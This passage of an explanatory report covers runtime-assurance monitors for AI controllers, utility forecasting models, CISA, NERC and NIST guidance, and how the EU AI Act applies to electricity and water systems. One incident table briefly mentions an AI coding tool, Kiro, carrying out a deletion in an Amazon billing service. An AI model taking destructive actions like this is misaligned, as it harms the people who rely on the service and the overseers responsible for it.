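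Control can also switch between the model and the monitor too often, which engineers call chattering. The monitor brakes, the shuttle slows slightly and becomes safe again, and the model regains control and accelerates. This cycle can repeat several times a second. The usual remedy is to require a larger safety margin before the model regains control. For example, the monitor could take over at 31.5 metres but return control only when the distance is above 40 metres. ASTM recommends preventing chattering but doesn't prescribe a method.

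An intermediate response can make false alarms less disruptive, as slowing down did for the taxiing aircraft. Delaying an emergency response, as Uber's software did, is much more dangerous because it uses up time when braking could help.

### Unsafe moments of handover

The simple controller may drive safely but still cause an accident at the moment it takes over from the model. If the model has just begun a sharp turn, sudden full braking could make the shuttle skid. Engineers would miss this problem if they tested the brakes only on a straight road.

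Designers can include the shuttle's manoeuvre in the state. The safe set would then allow a higher speed on a straight road than in a bend, and the monitor would reject any turn from which the shuttle could not brake safely. The simple controller can also run in the background so that it does not have to start up in an emergency. ASTM requires designers to ensure that switching between controllers causes no harmful jolts or swings in the system's behaviour.

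Handing control to a person is harder because a person cannot become alert in a tenth of a second. At 15 m/s, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond travels 37.5 metres before braking begins, more than the 31.5 metres at which the automatic brakes must act. A design that relies on people therefore has to warn them much earlier or include an automatic controller that keeps the system safe until they respond.

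### When there is no safe way to stop

The braking example is simple because a stationary shuttle is usually safe. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and shutting down a power grid causes an emergency. Even pulling over can cause harm when it is the wrong response to a collision, as it was for Cruise's taxi.

In such cases the simple controller has to keep the system running in a less ambitious way. An aircraft that cannot land safely can climb away and try again, but only while it has fuel. Cofer listed this manoeuvre among the next problems for his team. A grid operator could fall back on a fixed generating schedule with large reserves, which would cost more and become less suitable as demand changed. The safe set must therefore account for how long the fallback lasts. If a fixed pumping schedule can keep a town supplied for eight hours, the engineers should check that operators can find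 a better solution in that time.

A fallback that works for one machine can also fail when hundreds use it at once. During the San Francisco blackout, each waiting robotaxi may have been in a safe state when considered alone, but together the cars obstructed emergency crews. A safe set for a fleet would have to account for how many cars have stopped and which streets they block, and no single car can measure that.

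### Outputs with no safe set

Engineers can define a safe set for a distance, a voltage or a water level, but not for text, because no formula separates a sound repair order from a harmful one. Cofer raised a related doubt about images, asking whether a monitor can always be simpler to verify than the network it checks. To check that a road is empty, the monitor needs its own way of detecting people, and a reliable detector may be nearly as complicated as the model.

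A monitor can check the action instead of the text. In the water utility example, the language model swapped two pump numbers, so the plan removed a faulty pump's standby from service. A monitor could prevent this without interpreting the note, by blocking the removal of any standby pump while the vibration sensor on the main pump reads above a fixed limit. Unlike another model that reads the summary, this rule uses evidence from outside the chain.

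The rule would still let through many poor decisions, such as repairing a pump in the wrong week. It also works only where software can intercept a command. If a language model suggests first-aid instructions and a dispatcher reads them to a caller, only the dispatcher can stop a mistake. A fixed script approved by doctors could serve as the simple controller, but the dispatcher would have to recognize that the model's advice was wrong before switching to the script. For a few dangerous situations, such as when a caller reports that someone has stopped breathing, it may be safer to use the script every time and leave the model out.

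## Official guidance and law for AI in electricity and water systems

Runtime assurance protects equipment when a model sends it commands. Most models at electricity and water companies instead produce forecasts, alarms and advice, which other programs and people turn into commands. American guidance on these models is mostly voluntary. The European Union's binding rules start in December 2027, but they may not cover some of the most important models.

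### Where utilities use models

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools that ERCOT built. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts demand from large customers that can adjust their consumption. Both forecast up to a week ahead and update every hour. The tools average the predictions of seven models, and a neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging helps little if all seven models make the same mistake, for example during a kind of cold spell that is rare in their training data.

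Power generators also use AI to bid into electricity markets, run plants, predict maintenance and detect wildfires, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). The table ranks the main uses in electricity and water, from furthest from the equipment to closest. The steps and times are illustrative because companies organize their work differently.

| Use | Between the output and the equipment | Time to notice an error |
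|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance | Planner, supervisor, technician | Days or weeks |
| Forecasting demand | Scheduling program, operator, plant controller | Hours |
| Detecting faults | Operator who must choose a response, plant controller | Minutes |
| Advising operators | Operator who only has to accept, plant controller | Seconds or minutes |
| Direct control | At most, fixed limits in the controller | Often none |

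Extra steps help only if one of them can reject a wrong output. A scheduling program that accepts any forecast within the normal range passes on nearly all plausible errors, so its permeability to them is close to 1. A technician can correct a false prediction of failure by opening the generator and finding a sound bearing, but nobody opens a generator that the model has wrongly classified as healthy.

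There is the least opportunity to correct an AI model's errors when it controls equipment directly. Suppose a model sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks, and the controller accepts only doses between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre. The controller would reject a dose of 20 but accept a dose of 0.5 on a day when dirty river water needs 1.5.

### A forecast error and a failed power plant

In an invented example, a grid operator keeps 1,500 megawatts (MW) in reserve, from plants and batteries that can raise their output within minutes. A model forecasts the next evening's demand 1,000 MW too low. The figure looks normal, so the scheduling program accepts it and starts too few power plants. The operator makes up the difference from the reserve, and no customer notices. A 1,200 MW plant then fails, and the remaining 500 MW of reserve is too small to replace it.

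| Situation | Reserve needed (MW) | Reserve left (MW) | Shortfall (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error only | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Plant failure only | 1,200 | 300 | 0 |
| Both | 2,200 | 0 | 700 |

When generation falls short of demand, the frequency of the alternating current drops. If it drops too far, other plants disconnect to protect themselves and the whole grid can collapse. To prevent this, relays automatically cut power to some districts. At 2 kilowatts per home, a shortfall of 700 MW equals the demand of 350,000 homes. The relays are a crude safeguard, but they work the same way whether a model, a person or a broken turbine caused the shortfall.

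The grid needs 1,200 MW to cover the loss of this plant, so it became vulnerable once the forecast error passed 300 MW, long before the error reached 1,000 MW. Suppose that errors above 300 MW occur in 2% of hours and that the plant fails five times a year. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in ten years. But severe cold can both raise demand beyond the forecast and freeze equipment at the plant. If cold makes just one of the five yearly failures coincide with such an error, customers lose power every year.

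The operator could keep a forecast error from causing harm by comparing actual demand with the forecast throughout the day. If demand is 400 MW above the forecast by mid-afternoon and the gap is growing, the operator may have time to start another 700 MW of generation before the evening. A second forecast could give an earlier warning if it does not share the first one's mistake. The operator can use both checks without understanding why the model was wrong.

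### No confirmed failure so far

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a power cut or water failure caused by a machine-learning component. One reason may be that few models directly control equipment. Another is that errors can easily be left out of public records.

In the invented example, the forecast error alone would raise the operator's costs for an evening but cause no outage, so newspapers would have nothing to report. Even after an outage, investigators might blame "operator error" or "insufficient reserve" without asking which program had supplied the forecast. CISA recommends that logs identify an AI system separately from human users and other machines. Without such logs, an investigator may see only that somebody entered a bad setting.

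Wrong data can also remain in a grid operator's systems for months. ERCOT found that most unusual prices in its real-time market came from erroneous input to the program that dispatches power plants. Its rule-based checks could miss some of these problems for more than six months. ERCOT does not attribute the unusual prices to AI, but a model's plausible errors could be just as hard to find.

Companies have mixed incentives to report the errors they find. According to Mondaq, the body that sets North American grid standards considers self-reporting when it decides on penalties, which encourages disclosure. This incentive doesn't apply to errors that violated no standard. A confidential register of near misses would show more, especially if it included forecast errors that used up the reserve without causing an outage.

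### What CISA and its partners advise

In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology. It has four principles: understand AI, consider whether to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Utilities are not legally required to follow the guidance.

Under the second principle, a company should first check whether an established technology would work. NSA (2025) puts this more strongly in its summary, advising operators to adopt AI only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. CISA describes a fictional company that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company wants 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and it requires false alarms to be rare. CISA lists the risk that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed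 failure could be worse, particularly if the crew had stopped its regular inspections because it trusted the model.

The guidance sorts AI uses by the levels of the Purdue Model, a standard way to divide an industrial control system.

| Level | What it contains | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Detecting anomalies, balancing loads |
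| 2 | Supervision of one process | Warning of early equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work |

A low level does not always mean high risk, because a small model that flags unusual vibration at level 1 may do less harm than a forecast at level 4 on which the whole day's pumping depends. Utilities therefore also need to trace where each output is used. CISA asks them to keep an inventory of their AI components and of everything that relies on those components, which would help expose the undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues describe. Some control devices now come with built-in AI, so CISA also tells utilities to make vendors disclose these features and let the operator switch them off.

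#### Language models and safety decisions

CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false answers.

ERCOT had suggested a few months earlier that language models could recommend emergency actions, such as disconnecting customers. It also said that the models' limitations make them less reliable in critical applications and that they need expert oversight. These positions are compatible only if the operator, rather than the model, decides what to do. An operator who has one minute to prevent a blackout may have no time to question a recommendation, so the decision is really the operator's only if they can quickly compare the advice with something else, such as the measured frequency and a written procedure.

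#### One-way data flow

CISA prefers designs in which the control network pushes data out to a separate AI system that has no persistent connection back. An attacker who took over the model could not use it to reach the pumps, and the model could not send the pumps a mistaken command.

A model's error can still reach the control system through a person. Suppose a water utility sends its meter readings over a one-way connection to a model in the head office, the model recommends a pumping schedule, and an operator types that schedule into the control system. The one-way connection means that a person has to enter the schedule, but that person may copy it without checking. Because the model can't control equipment directly, this design suits forecasts and maintenance better than fast balancing of a grid.

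#### Human oversight and fallback

CISA wants people involved in critical decisions but warns that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators know about it. It advises utilities to limit AI's active control of systems when no person is in the loop. Where AI does update the control logic, safety thresholds or readings from other sensors should trigger human intervention.

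The guidance also says those people should know how often the model raises false alarms compared with how often real faults occur, the base rate problem that Colorado's dispatchers had with crash alerts. The guidance adds that they should learn to check a model against other sensors, or against what they can see and hear at the machine. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills operators need when it fails. A utility that names manual operation as its fallback should therefore make its staff practise it.

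CISA recommends thresholds at which a system returns to conventional automation or manual control. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. In the reserve example, a threshold on forecast accuracy would trigger the fallback only after actual demand had revealed the error. That might be early enough if the error appeared in the afternoon, but not if it appeared in the last ten minutes before the plant failed. The utility would also need to have kept its old forecasting program working.

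CISA sets no general numbers for these thresholds or for how fast an operator must respond, which is understandable because its guidance covers dams, factories and power grids. Someone still has to set those numbers for each kind of plant. CISA acknowledges that international technical standards for AI mostly suit ordinary office computing.

### NERC, NIST and the American states

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and a federal commission enforces them. Generators must meet these standards whether or not they use AI, but according to Mondaq, it is unclear whether a violation caused by an AI-driven decision would bring the same penalties as one caused by a person. NERC's security standards also require companies to control access to important grid computers, manage changes to them and assess their vulnerabilities.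 These requirements are difficult to meet with a model that its makers update often, but that difficulty also discourages utilities from replacing a critical model without review.

NERC's statements on AI in grid operations have been fairly positive. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a response to a federal request for information, concentrates on how AI could support reliability. NERC's newest proposals would regulate data centres as very large electricity customers, but would not test AI used in grid operations, such as a forecasting model in a control room. They would apply to computing sites that draw at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The proposals still need approval from NERC's board and federal regulators.

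NERC has also joined SAFERai.power, an Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) project with more than 25 founding members. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that the project will produce a list of failure modes and levels of autonomy, templates for recording evidence about a system, and an open-source assessment toolkit. Standard templates would let small utilities ask vendors the same questions as large ones. But the founding members include Microsoft and NVIDIA, so companies that sell AI are helping to write the tests for it. Their technical knowledge is useful, but publishing the test results as well as the toolkit would be the best protection against their influence.

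The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a critical infrastructure profile of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) outlines what this profile should contain. It would address predictable behaviour, clear explanations, fail-safe operation and graceful degradation (losing performance gradually instead of all at once). The paper's examples include a robot with backup safety systems and a deterministic fail-safe controller, which is close to the runtime assurance used in aircraft, and an optimization program that alerts its supervisors as its performance declines.

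Such an alert would help in the reserve example only if the program could detect that its forecast was getting worse. The concept note doesn't explain how to build or test that ability. It is an agenda and a request for examples from companies, so a utility cannot yet use it to show that a product is safe.

As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq. Only Arizona had a formal inquiry. The state asked electricity, gas and water companies how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October. Unlike NERC's standards, the inquiry covers water companies, and the answers could provide an inventory of AI use that other states lack.

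### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Point 2 of Annex III classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

How far this reaches depends on the meaning of "safety component". Article 3 defines it as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Recital 55, part of the introduction that guides interpretation, describes it more narrowly, as a system that directly protects infrastructure or people but is not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as one that monitors water pressure. The recital excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

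The demand model in the reserve example falls between these descriptions. It probably does not fit the recital's, because it plans generation rather than directly protecting anything, and a grid operator cannot work without some forecast. A lawyer could answer that it meets the second half of the definition in Article 3, because its failure helped cut off power to 350,000 homes, which endangers people who depend on medical equipment. The provider could also invoke Article 6, which exempts some systems that only prepare material for a later assessment, if they pose no significant risk. The rules that apply to a utility's pressure monitor may therefore not apply to its most consequential model.

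For systems that do count, three articles matter most here.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice abnormal behaviour, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The article sets no general limit on response times or on how many systems one person may oversee. A fleet with too few remote assistants could therefore leave requests unanswered for half an hour, even if every assistant had an effective stop button.

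Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can involve backups or fail-safe plans. The most dangerous feature of the invented forecast is that its large errors occur on the same cold evenings as plant failures. An average accuracy figure would not show this, so the utility would need a separate figure for those evenings.

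Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. Providers normally have 15 days after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A two-hour power cut is serious, but the operator reverses it by restoring the supply. If nobody was badly hurt and no property was seriously damaged, the provider might conclude that it didn't have to report the power cut. The requirement that a disruption be irreversible could therefore keep many near-disasters out of the records regulators need.

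The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The reporting duty depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is probably delayed too. For most systems already in service when the duties begin, the Act applies only if their design later changes significantly, so a utility could run an older model for years without meeting the new requirements. The delay gives companies time to prepare and standards bodies time to write the technical details, but it also gives companies about 16 more months to install systems that may escape the rules.

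### Which earlier incidents the Act would reach

Most of the incidents described earlier happened outside the EU. The table shows how the high-risk rules would apply if they were in force and the same systems were in service in the EU. It covers only point 2 of Annex III.

| Incident | Within point 2? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in Tempe and San Francisco | Probably not | Point 2 concerns managing traffic, and the Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle safety law |
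| Waymo's cars in the blackout | Probably not | The cars obstructed traffic but did not manage it |
| Cloudflare's bot model | Probably not | Its purpose is largely cybersecurity |
| Kiro's deletion at Amazon | No | A coding tool had no safety function in a billing service |
| Gun alert in Baltimore County | Probably not | Point 2 does not list school security |
| NATS flight plan failure | No | The program followed hand-written rules, and point 2 does not list air traffic |
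| Microsoft and El Dorado | No | Nobody has established that an AI component was involved |

Cloudflare is the closest case. Its network is critical digital infrastructure in the ordinary sense, and EU law counts content delivery networks as digital infrastructure. Customers use bot scores for more than security, such as stopping ticket touts, so a regulator could argue that the model is not "solely" for cybersecurity. The regulator would still have to show that the model was a safety component. Even then, Article 15 would have helped only if the provider's robustness work had covered the program that built the feature file, because the model's predictions did not cause the failure.

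Another part of Annex III covers AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching emergency services. It could apply to a program that ranks Crash Detection calls at a dispatch centre, but probably not to the detector in the phone.

The Act would still apply to a learned system that monitors pressure and shuts a valve before a pipe bursts, and a failure of that system could be worse than most of the outages in the table. Other laws fill some of the gaps. For example, the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires many energy, water and digital companies to report significant incidents, whether or not AI was involved. But regulators would learn little about AI from these reports unless the companies also recorded which models contributed to the failure.

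### How quickly utilities should adopt AI

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the United States is adopting AI in its infrastructure faster than it can protect against the risks. It proposes that federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations start now to apply established methods for making new technology resilient, before changes become too expensive or impractical.

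Pendleton and colleagues mainly compare the adoption of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison is imperfect because a forecast can be wrong without an attack, but in both cases delay makes the problem harder to fix. A utility can switch off a new advisory tool in an afternoon. Ten years later, after it has retired the old program and the staff who understood it have left, switching the tool off may take years. Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI itself depends on electricity, water and communications. If a utility's forecasting model runs in a distant data centre, a power cut there could remove the forecast just when grid operators need it.

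They describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid. ERCOT's account from 2025 is more modest, describing forecasting tools and an anomaly detector still in development. Adoption there has been slow because of poor data, limited staff training and models that are hard to explain. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a large grid operator in the eastern United States, likewise describes enormous potential that will take time to realize. This suggests that some of the largest operators still have time to add safeguards, though adoption may have sped up since.

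The case for adopting AI faster rests on the weaknesses of existing methods. ERCOT says older linear forecasting models fail to capture the complicated patterns of a grid with much wind and solar power. Its program for checking whether the grid could survive failures is so slow that staff have to limit how many failures they study in real time. If machine learning speeds this up, they could find a dangerous combination of failures before it happens. Utility Dive quotes EPRI's Jeremy Renshaw as saying that even executives who doubted AI five years ago are now using it in innovative projects. Their interest makes a general halt unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the projects work.

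*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, argues that attackers already use AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. Its recommendations, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, include making it easier to use AI for cyber defence in control systems. A defensive program that can isolate a suspicious controller could stop an attack, but a false alarm might disconnect a healthy pump. The EU's exclusion of cybersecurity components could leave such a program outside the high-risk rules, even though a wrong command from it would have the same physical effect as that command from any other software.

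The reserve example shows how to compare these risks. Suppose the old forecasting method is more than 300 MW too low in 4% of hours, and the new model in 2%. If there are five plant failures a year, independent of forecast errors, the new model reduces shortfalls from one every five years to one every ten. Keeping the old method would then cause more blackouts. But if the new model's errors occur during the same severe cold that stops power plants, it could be more dangerous than the old method despite its better average.

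A utility can compare a new model with its old program by running both through at least one winter and checking how each performs in the most difficult hours. It can use the new model's warnings immediately and keep the old program as a fallback. This lets utilities adopt new models fairly quickly for forecasts and maintenance. Adoption for direct control should be slower, because an error there can cause harm before anyone compares the two methods.

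### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown

Gartner, a consultancy, predicts that by 2028 misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Express Computer reports Gartner's example of a model that mistakes normal electricity demand for instability and disconnects customers unnecessarily. Unlike the wrong forecast in the reserve example, which did no harm without a second failure, this model would cause a blackout by itself. Spare generation could not prevent the blackout because there would be no shortage.

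The shutdown in Gartner's reported forecast is possible. An ordinary configuration mistake can spread through a large network within minutes, as happened with Cloudflare's feature file. But the reported forecast gives no probability or method for calculating one, and no failure of this kind has yet been confirmed, so there is no past rate from which to estimate it. Gartner also benefits when companies take such risks seriously, because it advises them on these risks. The forecast is more useful as a scenario for testing a grid's defences than as evidence that a shutdown is likely by a given year.

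It may also be hard to tell whether the prediction has come true. If an engineer enters a wrong limit in a conventional controller that acts on a model's forecast, some people would call the result an AI failure and others a configuration error. Gartner would need to specify how much of a country must lose service, for how long, and how the model must have contributed.

Gartner recommends testing updates on a full-scale digital twin (a simulation of the real infrastructure) and giving authorised operators a secure override. A digital twin could reveal the false disconnection if engineers simulate the kind of demand that triggers the model's error. An override also needs a simple controller that takes over immediately, since a grid cannot safely stop.
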